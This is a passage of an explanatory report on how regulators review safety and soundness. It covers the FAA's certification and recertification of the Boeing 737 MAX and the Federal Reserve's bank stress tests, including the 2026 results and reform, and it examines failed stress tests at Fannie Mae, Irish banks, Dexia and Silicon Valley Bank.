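More reviewers would still have been reading the same outdated safety assessment. After the Lion Air crash, FAA staff went back to Boeing's documents and concluded that an independent reviewer could not have fully understood MCAS from them. European and Canadian regulators also reviewed the MAX before it entered service and did not stop it. Someone who knew the design could see the flaw without much difficulty. In December 2015, a Boeing employee acting for the FAA asked in an email whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of one sensor.

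Weak independence therefore looks like a better explanation than staff numbers. The House committee documented four cases in which Boeing employees acting for the FAA failed to represent the FAA's interests. However, not all of these broke the rules, and the inspector general found no pressure on delegated staff that related directly to the MAX. Some people at Boeing also seem to have believed that pilots would cope. When an engineer asked in June 2016 whether repeated MCAS activations were a safety problem, a colleague thought not, although he recognized that a pilot who fought the system could end up with the stabilizer badly out of position.

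Sam Graves and Garret Graves, Republicans on the House committee, offered a more forgiving explanation, arguing that the FAA had followed its process and relied on assumptions that later needed rethinking (Air Freight News' *Ranking members Graves & Graves statement* (2020)). The DOT inspector general's office agreed in its 2021 report that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established process. This explanation is right in one important respect, because the four-second figure came from the FAA's own guidance. An engineer who spent more time checking Boeing's work against that guidance would have reached the same answer.

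But the assumption could have been tested, and Boeing's own simulator had already produced evidence against it. The FAA lacked people whose job was to question that assumption. It had very few specialists in human factors, the study of how people use machines, and nobody designed a test of how pilots would deal with a faulty MCAS.

Missing information probably did the most damage, because it also left the FAA with no reason to assign its few experts to MCAS. Even with accurate documents, though, the FAA also had to look closely at MCAS and doubt the four-second assumption to catch the flaw. If each of these three conditions had an independent 50% chance of being met, the FAA would have had a 12.5% chance of catching it. Hiring enough people to guarantee a close look would have raised that to 25%.

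### The second review

After the Lion Air crash, the FAA told pilots how to respond to a runaway stabilizer but let the MAX keep flying. In a December 2018 risk analysis, it estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA grounded the aircraft on March 13, 2019, three days after the second crash and after China, the European Union and Canada had acted. It did not clear the MAX to fly again until November 18, 2020.

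The FAA reported in its *Summary of the FAA's Review of the Boeing 737 MAX* that the review took more than 60,000 staff hours, or about 29 person-years. That is nearly a third of the time the agency spent on the entire Boeing 787. The review covered seven safety issues, including MCAS's reliance on a single sensor, its repeated activations, its power over the stabilizer and the response expected from pilots. It also looked for other failures that could make the stabilizer run away, and for gaps in maintenance procedures.

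The new MCAS compares the readings from both angle-of-attack sensors and shuts off if they disagree. It activates only once each time the angle rises too high, and pilots can always overpower it by pulling on the control column. Pilots also have to train in a simulator, a requirement Boeing had worked hard to avoid.

This time the FAA made the compliance findings on the design changes itself, according to HSToday. It also appointed a board of independent experts to evaluate the new MCAS, as the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022) describes. Even so, the staff of the Senate Commerce Committee concluded that Boeing had improperly influenced the FAA's simulator tests of pilot reaction times, which were a check on the assumption that had failed.

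### The 2020 law and the door plug

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now give the FAA safety-critical information, such as the details of systems like MCAS, and the FAA must approve each employee who acts on its behalf. The law prohibits interference with those employees and allows larger fines. It also limits delegation for new or unusual features until the FAA has reviewed the assumptions about how pilots will respond.

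These provisions deal with much of what went wrong, but they still depend on people recognizing which information is critical. Congress also made an exception to one of its rules almost as soon as it took effect. The law barred the FAA from certifying airliners without a modern crew-alerting system after December 2022. The 737 MAX doesn't have one, and the MAX 7 and MAX 10 had not been certified by then. Congress exempted them and required other safety improvements to the MAX instead.

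On January 5, 2024, a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew out of an almost new Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight. Nobody died. Investigators found that four bolts that should have held the plug in place were missing. Workers at Boeing's factory had removed the plug to repair nearby rivets, and nobody had properly reinstalled it or recorded its removal.

Unlike MCAS, this was a production failure. The approved design would have been safe if Boeing had built the aircraft to match it, so even a perfect design review would have missed the problem. Catching it was the job of factory inspections, which were also weak. DOT OIG's *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024) concluded that the FAA's processes for finding and fixing production problems were not effective.

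Boeing still certifies much of its own work. In 2025 the FAA renewed the company's delegated authority for three years, and it has since let the company certify finished aircraft again. In June 2026 the DOT inspector general still listed two of its 14 recommendations from 2021 as open. One is for the FAA to update the rule for amended designs, under which Boeing never had to re-examine the angle-of-attack sensor. The FAA has since certified the MAX 7 and MAX 10, both amended designs.

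## How the Federal Reserve stress tests large banks

In early 2009 investors could not tell which of the largest American banks would survive the financial crisis, so they were reluctant to lend to any of them. The Federal Reserve (the Fed) and two other regulators tested the 19 biggest at once and published the results for each bank. The Fed now runs a similar test every year. Unlike a new drug or an aircraft design, a bank is already in business when the Fed tests it, so the Fed uses the results to set how much capital the bank must hold.

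Capital is the part of a bank's funding that belongs to its shareholders. If a bank makes $100 of loans with $90 from depositors and other lenders and $10 from shareholders, it can lose $10 before it owes more than it owns. Regulators compare capital with risk-weighted assets, a total in which most business loans count at full value, ordinary mortgages at about half and US government bonds at zero. The main measure today is the common equity tier 1 (CET1) ratio, which uses only the capital that absorbs losses most reliably.

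### The 2009 test

More than 150 examiners, economists, accountants and other specialists worked on the first test, according to *Statement regarding the Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* (2009) by Ben Bernanke, then the Fed's chairman. The work took about ten weeks, from late February to May 7. If 150 people worked normal hours throughout, they spent about 60,000 hours, or 29 person-years, roughly what the FAA spent on its second review of the 737 MAX. That is only 1.5 person-years for each of the 19 banks, which together held two-thirds of the assets in the US banking system.

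A team this small could run the test because the banks made the first estimates themselves. Each bank projected its losses and income for 2009 and 2010 under an expected recession and a worse one. The supervisors compared the banks' estimates with each other and with their own models, and changed those that looked too optimistic. In the worse scenario, a bank needed to finish 2010 with common equity equal to at least 4% of its risk-weighted assets, and a broader measure of capital equal to at least 6%.

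The Federal Reserve's *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* (2009) gives these totals for the worse scenario:

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Projected losses in 2009 and 2010 | $599 billion |
| Income and reserves available to absorb them | $363 billion |
| Extra capital needed, counting from the end of 2008 | $185 billion |
| Capital that banks had already raised or arranged by May | $110 billion |
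| Capital still needed | $75 billion |

Ten of the 19 banks still needed capital, and Bank of America needed $34 billion. Projected loan losses were 9.1% over two years, a higher rate than American banks suffered in the 1930s. The scenario was less extreme than that loss rate suggests. It assumed unemployment would average 8.9% in 2009, and the actual average was 9.3%, although unemployment in 2010 was lower than the scenario assumed.

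The government had also promised that the Treasury would cover any shortfall by buying shares in banks that could not raise the money privately by November. By then the ten banks had added more than $77 billion of common equity, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas (2009). None of them used the Treasury's new program, but the car lender GMAC got more public money from a separate one. Most of the $110 billion in the table came from Citigroup, largely because its investors swapped preferred shares for common ones. The government swapped $25 billion of its own. The exchange gave Citigroup capital that absorbed losses better, but brought in little new money.

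There is fairly good evidence that investors believed the results. Wells Fargo sold more than $7 billion of new shares the day after publication. In a 2010 study of banks' share prices around the announcement, Stavros Peristiani, Donald Morgan and Vanessa Savino of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that investors had largely worked out beforehand which banks would need capital, but not how much. Shares did worse at banks whose shortfall was bigger than investors seemed to expect. Investors would probably not have reacted this way if they had thought the numbers were invented.

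It is harder to say how much of the recovery came from the analysis and how much from the promised money. An investor who knows that the Treasury will fill any gap does not need to know its exact size. The promise also made it safer for supervisors to report bad news, because announcing a $34 billion shortfall with no way to fill it could have started a run on the bank. Bank shares had been rising since early March, two months before the results, and the FDIC was guaranteeing new bank debt. (European regulators, who had no comparable common fund, had much less success with their early tests.)

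On the other hand, the government had already put well over $100 billion into banks in late 2008 without ending the panic, so money alone probably would not have been enough in 2009. The share prices also show that investors learned something specific about each bank. The analysis probably helped a good deal, but its separate effect is unknown because the U.S. test that spring came with a backstop.

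### The scenario

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 made stress testing a permanent duty of the Fed. The tests now cover banks with at least $100 billion in assets. The largest and most complex banks take part every year and the others every two years, so the test included 22 banks in 2025 and 32 in 2026.

Each year the Fed writes one scenario for a severe recession and applies it to every bank it tests. In the 2026 scenario, unemployment rises by 5.5 percentage points to 10%, the economy shrinks by 4.6%, house prices fall by 30%, commercial property prices by 39% and share prices by 58%. The recession and recovery cover nine quarters. The Fed tries to make the scenario harsher when the economy is strong, because banks tend to take more risks in good times. For instance, if unemployment always rises to 10% in the scenario, it rises by six points when it starts at 4% but by only four when it starts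 at 6%.

Banks that trade heavily also face a sudden market shock, in which the prices of bonds, shares, currencies and other assets move sharply. Some of them, along with banks that hold large amounts of assets for others, must also assume that their largest trading partner defaults (Federal Reserve, 2026). Ten banks faced one or both of these shocks in 2026.

### Data and models

The Fed has much more detailed data than outside analysts, who see mostly totals in a bank's published accounts. Banks file confidential reports with the Fed, known as the FR Y-14, some monthly, some quarterly and some annually. For mortgages and credit cards, they report individual loans or accounts, with details such as the borrower's credit score, the balance and whether payments are late. They also report each business or commercial property loan of at least $1 million, the bonds they own, and how much their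 trading positions would gain or lose if market prices moved.

These records let the Fed distinguish between banks that look alike from the outside. Suppose two banks each have $50 billion of mortgages. The first bank's borrowers typically owe 50% of what their homes are worth, and the second bank's borrowers owe 90%. If house prices fall by 30%, a home that was worth $100,000 is now worth $70,000, which still covers a $50,000 loan at the first bank but not a $90,000 loan at the second.

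Since the bank supplies the data, it could also leave things out. Banks are legally required to file the reports, false reports can bring heavy penalties, and the chief financial officers of the biggest banks must vouch for the reports' accuracy. If the data on a group of loans are too poor to use, the Fed can assume an unusually high loss rate, which gives the bank a reason to fix the data. For a group of loans too small to matter much, the Fed generally uses the median loss rate. This is probably why at least eight banks in the 2026 results had the same projected loss rate on credit cards, 17.4%.

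Unlike in 2009, the Fed uses its own models to project losses and income. For many types of loan, the calculation is:

expected loss = chance of default × share of the debt lost after default × amount owed at default

If a business owes a bank $10 million, has a 20% chance of defaulting in the scenario and would leave 45% of the debt unpaid if it defaulted, the loan adds $900,000 to the bank's projected losses. That is 9% of the loan, the same as the average loss rate on business loans in the 2026 test. The chance of default and the unpaid share both depend on the scenario. For example, a hotel becomes more likely to default as unemployment rises, and the bank recovers less by selling the building as property prices fall.

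Other models project interest income, fees, operating costs and trading losses. The Fed uses the same models for every bank and assumes that each bank's assets stay roughly the same size. This makes the results comparable and stops a bank from passing by promising to cut its lending in a crisis. But a mistake in a shared model could make many banks at once look safer than they are.

Fed staff who did not build a model review its theory, data and code, and compare its projections with past losses and with other models. But modern American data contain only one long, severe banking crisis, from 2007 to 2009, and a model can closely fit the losses from that crisis and still be wrong about the next one. In 2016 the Government Accountability Office found that the Fed checked its models one by one but had not worked out how their errors could combine in the final capital ratios. Outsiders need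 to know this combined error because a bank passes or fails on the final ratio.

### Calendar and staff

The data for the 2026 test describe each bank as it stood on the last day of 2025. The Fed published the results 25 weeks later:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| October 2025 | Fed publishes draft scenarios for comment |
| December 31, 2025 | Date of the balance sheets under test |
| February 4, 2026 | Fed publishes the final scenarios |
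| By early April 2026 | Banks finish filing year-end data |
| June 24, 2026 | Fed publishes the results |

In a normal year, the Federal Reserve sets each bank's new capital requirement by the end of August, after the test results are out, and the requirement takes effect on October 1. A fixed date works better for stress tests than for drug or aircraft reviews in one respect, because a bank cannot delay its test by submitting late or incomplete evidence. But the results describe a balance sheet that is six months old when they appear, and the bank may have bought new assets or lost depositors since then.

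The Fed does not publish how many people work on the test. Its supervision division in Washington had about 500 employees in late 2025, when Michelle Bowman, the vice chair for supervision, announced plans to cut that to about 350 by the end of 2026. Only some of them work on stress tests, and economists in other divisions and staff at the 12 regional Reserve Banks also contribute. Many of these people will have run the same test before, with largely the same models. The time needed for one year's test therefore understates the effort behind it, much as the hours for one drug review leave out the FDA's shared work.

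### One bank in round numbers

Suppose that a bank has $200 billion of risk-weighted assets and $24 billion of CET1 capital, so its ratio starts at 12%. In the scenario, its capital reaches its lowest point after six quarters. Up to then, the Fed projects:

| Item | Amount | CET1 ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Starting capital | $24.0 billion | 12.0% |
| Income after running costs, before loan losses | +$9.0 billion | |
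| Loan losses, including money set aside for later ones | −$16.0 billion | |
| Trading and other losses | −$0.5 billion | |
| Tax reduction because of the losses | +$1.5 billion | |
| Capital at the lowest point | $18.0 billion | 9.0% |

The bank still earns $9 billion during the recession, which offsets part of its $16.5 billion in losses, so its capital falls by only $6 billion after tax. Its capital ratio recovers in the last three quarters as it returns to profit. The Fed uses the lowest ratio, however, because a bank that ran out of capital in the sixth quarter might not still be open in the ninth.

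The fall of three percentage points becomes the main part of the bank's stress capital buffer. The Fed adds the common dividends that the bank plans to pay over four quarters. If these come to $1 billion, or 0.5% of risk-weighted assets, the buffer is 3.5%. The buffer cannot be less than 2.5%. With the 4.5% minimum that applies to every bank, the requirement is 8%. The largest and most connected banks must also meet a surcharge, because their failure would do more damage.

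This hypothetical bank holds 12%, four points more than it needs. If a real recession later reduced its ratio to 6.5%, it would be 1.5 points short of its requirement, with 2 points of its 3.5-point buffer left. The Fed's rules would then limit dividends, share buybacks and senior staff's bonuses to 40% of recent profits. The limit falls as the buffer shrinks, reaching zero when a quarter or less remains. If the ratio drops below the 4.5% minimum, regulators can intervene much more forcefully.

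These consequences are automatic, which helps make the result credible because nobody at the Fed has to decide whether to punish a powerful bank. Before 2020, the Fed had more discretion and could reject a bank's plan to pay dividends. It rejected Citigroup's plan in 2014 because of weaknesses in the bank's planning, even though Citigroup's projected capital stayed above the minimum. Now a weak result normally raises a bank's capital requirement, even if the bank is nowhere near failing.

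Banks can ask the Fed to reconsider their capital buffers. After the 2025 test, it lowered Morgan Stanley's from 5.1% to 4.3% (Federal Reserve, 2025). Appeals can correct buffers that are mistakenly high but not ones that are too low, because banks have no reason to appeal those.

### What a bank has shown by passing

A passing result means the Fed's models project that the bank's capital would stay above the minimum if the economy followed the scenario and the bank's balance sheet stayed about the same size. The scenarios "are not forecasts", as ABA Banking Journal's *Fed finalizes annual stress test scenarios for large banks* (2026) notes, and the Fed does not attach a probability to them. A passing result therefore comes with no probability, unlike the FAA's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours or the FDA's 1 in 40 chance of passing a useless drug.

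To estimate a bank's chance of failure, an investor would also need to know how likely such a recession is and how the bank would do in other kinds of trouble. Suppose a bank that passed has a 4% chance of failing in a recession like the scenario, because the models might be wrong, and a 0.5% chance of failing otherwise. If there is a 5% chance of such a recession, the total risk is:

0.05 × 4% + 0.95 × 0.5% = about 0.7%

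More than two-thirds of that risk comes from outside the scenario. For example, the bank could lose money to fraud, or interest rates could rise when the scenario has them falling. The capital test also assumes that the bank can keep funding itself, but Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023 when its depositors withdrew their money.

The margin by which a bank passes also matters. The lowest projected ratio in the 2026 test was 6.7%, at First Citizens, 2.2 points above the 4.5% minimum. The published results do not include a margin of error, but if the models' errors followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, First Citizens would have about a 7% chance of falling below the minimum in the scenario. The chance would be negligible for JPMorgan Chase, whose lowest ratio was 12.6%. Investors should therefore draw different conclusions about the two banks even though both passed,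 and they can do so because the Fed publishes each bank's ratios instead of only a list of 32 passes.

### The 2026 results

All 32 banks stayed above the minimum. The Federal Reserve (2026) projected $708 billion of losses, including $203 billion on credit cards and $158 billion on business loans. The banks' combined CET1 ratio fell from 12.8% to 11.2% at its lowest and ended at 12.7%. Some of the results were:

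| Bank | Starting ratio | Lowest projected ratio | Pre-tax income over nine quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital One | 14.3% | 11.0% | −$13.9 billion |
| Charles Schwab | 30.4% | 32.2% | +$15.9 billion |
| First Citizens | 11.2% | 6.7% | −$8.2 billion |
| JPMorgan Chase | 14.6% | 12.6% | −$0.3 billion |
| Wells Fargo | 10.6% | 9.2% | −$18.2 billion |
| All 32 banks | 12.8% | 11.2% | +$1.2 billion |

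Over the full nine quarters, the banks' income almost exactly covered their losses, but their capital still fell because the losses came sooner than the income. Results differed mainly because the banks make different kinds of loans. The Fed projected that Capital One, which has a large credit card business, would lose 17.1% of its loans, and that Schwab, which lends little and mostly to safe borrowers, would lose 0.7%. JPMorgan lost money before tax in the scenario, but its capital ratio ended at 15.0%, slightly higher than it began, partly because falling interest rates raised the value of its bonds.

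The drop of 1.6 percentage points was the smallest since at least 2020. This does not show that banks had become safer, because both the scenario and the group of banks had changed. The economy shrank by 4.6% in the 2026 scenario, compared with 7.8% in the 2025 scenario, although commercial property and share prices fell further in the 2026 scenario. The Fed attributes most of the improvement to higher interest income, partly because the banks had recently been earning more and partly because interest rates fell less in the new scenario.

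The results did not change any bank's capital requirement, because in February the Fed had frozen the stress capital buffers until 2027 to give itself time to revise its models. After the banks passed, they paid out record amounts in dividends and share buybacks, according to the Chinese financial journalist 鲍 in *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*. So for one year the test gave the public new information about the banks, but a bank that did badly would not have had to hold more capital.

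### The transparency reform

For most of the test's history, the Fed described its models only in general terms and wrote its scenarios without asking for comments. In 2019 it began publishing much more about the models, including projected loss rates for groups of similar loans. Banks still complained that they could not predict their own requirements, which sometimes changed sharply from year to year.

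In December 2024 the Fed announced that it would seek comments on major changes to its stress tests. The title of its press release, *Due to evolving legal landscape & changes in the framework* (2024), shows that it was worried about the courts. Bank lobby groups sued the next day, arguing that the models and scenarios in effect set legal requirements and that the Fed therefore had to publish them for comment like any other rule.

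In April 2025 the Fed proposed averaging each bank's results over two years. In October it published the models and a new framework for designing scenarios, and proposed to seek comments on both in future. ABA Banking Journal's *Fed advances proposal to add transparency to large bank stress tests* (2025) reports that the October proposal would also move the date of the data from December 31 to September 30. According to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, the Fed would publish draft scenarios by October 15 each year, allow at least 30 days for comments and publish the final version by February 15. It would then publish full documentation of the models by May 15. Banks would therefore see the draft scenarios only after the date of the balance sheets being tested, too late to rearrange them to suit the scenarios.

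The Fed adopted the reform on September 30, 2026, by a vote of 6 to 1 (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). The final rules closely follow the proposals. The Fed will invite comments every year on its scenarios and on major changes to its models. Banks with large trading businesses will face two market shocks each year, and the shock that causes the larger loss will count. Michael Barr, who cast the only vote against the reform, warned that it would significantly weaken the test.

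The Fed will begin averaging two years of results in 2028, so that it uses only results from models that have been through public comment. It expects the whole reform to cut yearly changes in capital requirements by about half, without much effect on their overall level. Averaging alone would halve the typical change if a bank's results varied at random from year to year. But averaging also delays the response to a real change in risk. If a bank's projected fall in capital goes from three percentage points to five and stays there, its buffer will rise by one point in the first year and another in the second.

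The Fed is still revising the models. When it adopted the reform, it also asked for comments on a new way to project banks' income from fees and other sources besides interest. That income came to $995 billion in the 2026 test, more than the total projected losses, so a modest error in the model could change the results considerably.

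## Stress tests that cleared institutions shortly before they failed

Another US agency had tied capital requirements for the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to a stress test years before the Fed ran its first. Both companies passed every quarter until the government took them over in 2008. In July 2010 European regulators passed Ireland's two biggest banks, four months before Ireland needed an international rescue. A year later the regulators passed the Franco-Belgian bank Dexia, which needed a rescue within three months. Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023 before it had taken the Fed's test, but its supervisors had rated its capital and liquidity satisfactory.

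### Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac: an outdated model

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy or guarantee mortgages, so they lose money when borrowers default. By mid-2008 they owned or guaranteed about $5.2 trillion of US home loans. In 1992 Congress created the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO) to supervise them and told it to design a stress test. Designing it took OFHEO almost a decade. When the test took effect in 2002, Joseph Stiglitz and two other economists wrote in a paper published by Fannie Mae that a company meeting the standard had an "effectively zero" risk of insolvency.

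The test projected losses over ten years of falling house prices and large changes in interest rates. The accounts both companies reported at the time showed more capital than the test required in all 24 quarters it was in force. In September 2008 the government judged them insolvent and took control, and they eventually received $187.5 billion from the Treasury.

Frame, Gerardi and Willen (2015), in *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, rebuilt the part of the test that covered 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, about three-quarters of the companies' business. OFHEO had estimated its model from loans made between 1979 and 1997 and never updated the estimates. In the older data, a loan for more than 90% of a home's value was about four times as likely to default as one for less than 60%. By the end of 2008, it was 16 times as likely. Even when given the true path of house prices and interest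 rates, the model predicted that only about 0.5% of the loans held at the end of 2007 would default within two years, but about 2% did. OFHEO would therefore have badly underestimated defaults even if it had foreseen the crash.

They then re-estimated the model every quarter with newer data. In a third version, they also added factors such as local unemployment and county house prices. The law required the companies to hold capital of at least 0.45% of the loans they guaranteed. In OFHEO's own scenario, the three versions gave these results:

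| Model | Projected losses first exceed 0.45% | Projected losses when the companies failed |
|---|---|---|
| OFHEO's original | Third quarter of 2008 | 0.51% |
| Re-estimated every quarter | Fourth quarter of 2007 | 1.70% |
| Re-estimated, with added factors | Second quarter of 2007 | 3.70% |

The original model gave a warning only in the quarter the companies failed, while the best version would have given one five quarters earlier. The scenario was also too mild. House prices fell by 11% in the scenario but by 18% in reality. The scenario also had prices rising slightly for the first two and a half years, when new loans are most likely to default. With actual house prices, the best version would have shown a capital shortfall in the third quarter of 2006, two years before the collapse.

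Frame and colleagues used hindsight to choose what to add to the test, but their improved version would still have passed both companies in 2005 because it covered only the loans the companies already held. More than half of the companies' mortgages that defaulted in 2008 dated from 2006 and 2007.

OFHEO didn't re-estimate its model, although this is routine work and it had the data and plenty of time. It lacked the independence to change a test that the two companies it regulated liked. The law required a test that anyone with the data could reproduce, and OFHEO published every equation and number in it. Any important change therefore meant proposing a new rule, taking comments, clearing it with other agencies and publishing it again. The companies could also put pressure on OFHEO through Congress, which controlled its budget each year. They spent $172.4 million on lobbying between 1998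 and 2007. After OFHEO investigated Fannie Mae's accounts, its initial budget for 2005 came with a condition that its director be replaced before it could spend the money.

### The Irish banks in 2010: nobody checked the loans

In 2010, the Committee of European Banking Supervisors, which brought together national regulators, tested whether 91 banks could absorb losses on loans and investments, including government bonds (CEBS, 2010). To pass, a bank needed capital of at least 6% of its risk-weighted assets at the end of the scenario, on a broader measure of capital than CET1. Only seven banks failed, and together they needed €3.5 billion in extra capital. According to interest.co.nz, Bank of Ireland's ratio fell from 9.2% to 7.1% and Allied Irish Banks' from 7.0% to 6.5%, so both passed.

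Many people doubted the results immediately. Dow Jones Newswires noted that the banks had received good marks from "month-long tests" after months of crisis. That November, Ireland agreed to an €85 billion rescue by the European Union and the International Monetary Fund, largely because of its banks' losses on property loans.

Regulators had supplied the scenario, but the banks calculated their own losses and national supervisors checked the results. This works only if a bank's records describe its loans accurately. Suppose a bank has €100 billion of risk-weighted assets, including €30 billion of property loans, and ends the test with €6.5 billion of capital, the same ratio as Allied Irish. If it has underestimated its losses on the property loans by €600 million, or 2% of their value, it should have failed, but a supervisor who checks only its arithmetic will not find the missing losses.

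In March 2011 Ireland's central bank published a new test, for which it had hired outside specialists to estimate losses on the banks' loans. It found that four Irish banks needed €24 billion more capital, including €13.3 billion for Allied Irish. The earlier test had found a shortfall of only €3.5 billion across Europe, none of it in Ireland. Some of the difference came from a higher capital standard and a worsening economy.

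Europe also had no equivalent of the US Treasury's 2009 promise to cover any capital shortfall. Each government had to rescue its own banks, and Ireland had already guaranteed most of its banks' debts, so news of a huge shortfall could have made it harder for the Irish government to borrow. Investors knew that regulators had a strong reason not to find losses, so they had grounds to doubt a pass even if nobody hid losses deliberately.

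### Dexia in 2011: the scenario left out the main danger

A new agency, the European Banking Authority (EBA), ran the next test. It was stricter in some ways because it counted only high-quality capital and set the pass mark at 5%. Eight of the 90 banks failed, with a combined capital shortfall of €2.5 billion, and another 16 scored between 5% and 6%, according to Agence Europe's *Barnier says stress tests are earnest and credible*. The German bank Helaba withdrew because it disagreed with the method, an option large American banks don't have. EBA (2011) recommended that national authorities give failing banks three months to present a plan for raising capital.

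The *Financial Times*, quoted in Better Markets' *Dexia poses setback for EBA stress tests* (2011), reported that Dexia had come out of the test as one of the safest banks in Europe. Less than 12 weeks after the results, it was close to collapse. France, Belgium and Luxembourg later guaranteed up to €90 billion of its borrowing.

Dexia owned many bonds, and investors had begun to fear that some European governments would not repay theirs. A bank's losses on such bonds in a stress test depend on how it classifies them. Bonds in its "trading book" are for sale, so it values them at market prices. It holds bonds in its "banking book" to earn interest, and can usually leave their value unchanged unless it expects the borrower to default. None of the EBA's scenarios included a government default. Its method, which beSpacific quotes, reduced the value of government bonds in the trading book but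 only required banks to set aside somewhat more money for those in the banking book.

Suppose a bank has €100 billion of risk-weighted assets and €9 billion of capital. It holds €10 billion of a troubled government's bonds, with €1 billion in its trading book and €9 billion in its banking book. If the stress test cuts the value of the trading-book bonds by 20% and requires provisions of 3% against the banking-book bonds, the bank loses €0.47 billion and its capital ratio stays above 8.5%. If the government repays only half of what it owes, the bank loses €5 billion and its ratio falls to 4%, below the pass mark. In October 2011 European leaders agreed with banks on a 50% cut in the face value of privately held Greek bonds.

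Andrea Enria, the EBA's chairman, admitted that the test had not reassured markets, "especially due to the treatment of sovereign exposures" (City A.M.'s *Regulator admits bank stress tests failed on sovereign debt*). The European Commission, however, argued that Dexia's troubles did not discredit the test, because government bond markets had deteriorated since July (Agence Europe's *Commission defends stress tests amidst concerns about Dexia* (2011)). This is a weak defence, since a stress test is supposed to cover a deterioration, and investors had been worrying about this one for more than a year. The Commission's stronger argument was that the test was open. The EBA had published each bank's holdings of government bonds, so investors could work out themselves what a default would cost.

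A default scenario might still have missed the immediate cause of Dexia's collapse. The bank paid for long-term bonds with short-term loans, and its lenders stopped renewing those loans. Capital tests are designed on the assumption that lenders will keep renewing.

### Silicon Valley Bank in 2023: supervisors knew but were slow to act

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 as technology companies deposited their money there. Most of these deposits were too large for federal insurance to cover in full. The bank put much of the money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. On March 8, 2023, it announced a $1.8 billion loss on bonds it had sold. Depositors withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and managers expected them to withdraw over $100 billion more the day after, according to the Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* of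 its review of the failure. The two sums made up about 85% of the bank's deposits. Regulators closed the bank on March 10.

Silicon Valley Bank crossed the $100 billion threshold for the Fed's stress test in June 2021, but the rules did not require it to take part until 2024. Congress and the Fed had relaxed those rules in 2018 and 2019. The Fed found that under the earlier rules, the bank would have taken the test every year from 2020.

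Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) would probably have passed the Federal Reserve's 2022 stress test. *2022 Stress Test Scenarios* (2022) describes a severe scenario in which short-term interest rates stay near zero and the ten-year rate falls from about 1.5% to 0.75%. That fall would raise the value of a ten-year bond paying 1.5% by about 7%. But the ten-year rate had risen to about 4% by early March 2023, which would cut the same bond's value by about 20%. The test would therefore have counted SVB's greatest weakness, its exposure to interest rates, as a strength. Only the market shock for big trading banks included rising rates. OFHEO's much older test had included both a rise and a fall in rates.

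Senator John Kennedy compared the 2022 test to checking a COVID patient for cholera, according to Roll Call's *Fed's Barr* (2023). Michael Barr, then the Fed's vice chair for supervision, replied that stress tests are not regulators' main way of finding interest rate risk. That is true, but the Fed published the scenarios only weeks before it began raising rates. Steven Kelly of the Yale Program on Financial Stability said the danger was already clear by then, in CU Times' *Fed's bank tests overlooked risk of rapid rise in interest rates* (2023). The scenario, which assumed that mortgage rates would peak at 3.8%, was soon out of date. The American Bankers Association's *2022 stress test results and emerging headwinds* (2022) noted that some financial conditions had already tightened further than the scenario assumed.

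SVB's official capital figures were not alarming either. At the end of 2022 it reported $13.7 billion of CET1 capital, a ratio of 12.1%. Under the older rules, subtracting $1.9 billion of losses on bonds it might sell would have lowered the ratio to 10.4%, still comfortably above the minimum. Neither ratio included losses on bonds it planned to keep until they matured. Those losses were about $15 billion before tax, more than its capital.

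Kupiec (2023) told a Senate committee that anyone could have seen from SVB's regulatory filings, without a stress test, that the bank was probably insolvent at market prices. He also said the 2018 law had nothing to do with the failure. The Fed disagreed in its review, where its best evidence concerns liquidity. Under the older rules, SVB would have been about 9% short of the liquid assets it needed in December 2022 and 17% short in February 2023. That might have forced it to change course, although it could also have grown more slowly to avoid those rules.

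Fed staff had noticed the problem. In June 2022 they listed SVB among the banks with the largest unrealized losses relative to capital, according to the *Additional Topics* chapter of the Federal Reserve's review. SVB was bigger than any bank ranked above it. On February 14, 2023, staff named SVB in a briefing to the Fed's governors. The bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. It had also been failing its own liquidity stress test since July 2022, and its managers had responded partly by making the test's assumptions milder.

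In August 2022, supervisors gave Silicon Valley Bank the highest possible rating for capital and a satisfactory one for liquidity. They spent more than seven months drafting an agreement requiring the bank to fix its risk management, but the bank failed before they delivered it. Supervisory staff told reviewers they had felt pressure to collect more evidence before acting and to reduce the burden on banks.

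Understaffing may explain some of the delay. About eight people supervised SVB until early 2021, and scheduled supervision hours fell by more than 40% between 2017 and 2020, while the bank was growing fast. But the team then grew to 20, and most of the important findings came after that. By the second half of 2022, the main problem was supervisors' unwillingness to act on what they already knew.

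### The 2014 review: reading the files

The European Central Bank (ECB) was due to take over supervising the euro area's largest banks in November 2014. It had a strong reason to search thoroughly for losses before then, because it would have to deal with any it missed. It combined a stress test with an asset quality review, in which supervisors checked whether the banks' loans were worth what the banks claimed.

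The exercise covered 130 banks and took 12 months. About 6,000 people from the ECB, national supervisors and private firms worked on it, according to the ECB's *Assessment of 130 euro area banks in 2014*. If they averaged only three months each, that is 1,500 person-years, or more than 11 per bank. The American test of 2009 took about 1.5 person-years per bank.

Reviewers examined the files of about 119,000 borrowers, chosen from the riskiest parts of the banks' loan books. They checked whether each borrower was really keeping up with payments, what the property or other collateral was worth, and whether the bank had set aside enough for losses. Where they found errors, they applied similar corrections to comparable loans outside the sample. The ECB's *Transcript of the comprehensive assessment press conference (with Q&A)* (2014) gives the main results:

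| Finding | Amount |
|---|---|
| Reduction in the value of banks' assets | €48 billion |
| of which from reading individual files | €15.4 billion |
| of which from applying the corrections to similar loans | €10.3 billion |
| Increase in loans and other assets counted as non-performing | €136 billion |
| Capital shortfall, at 25 banks | €25 billion |

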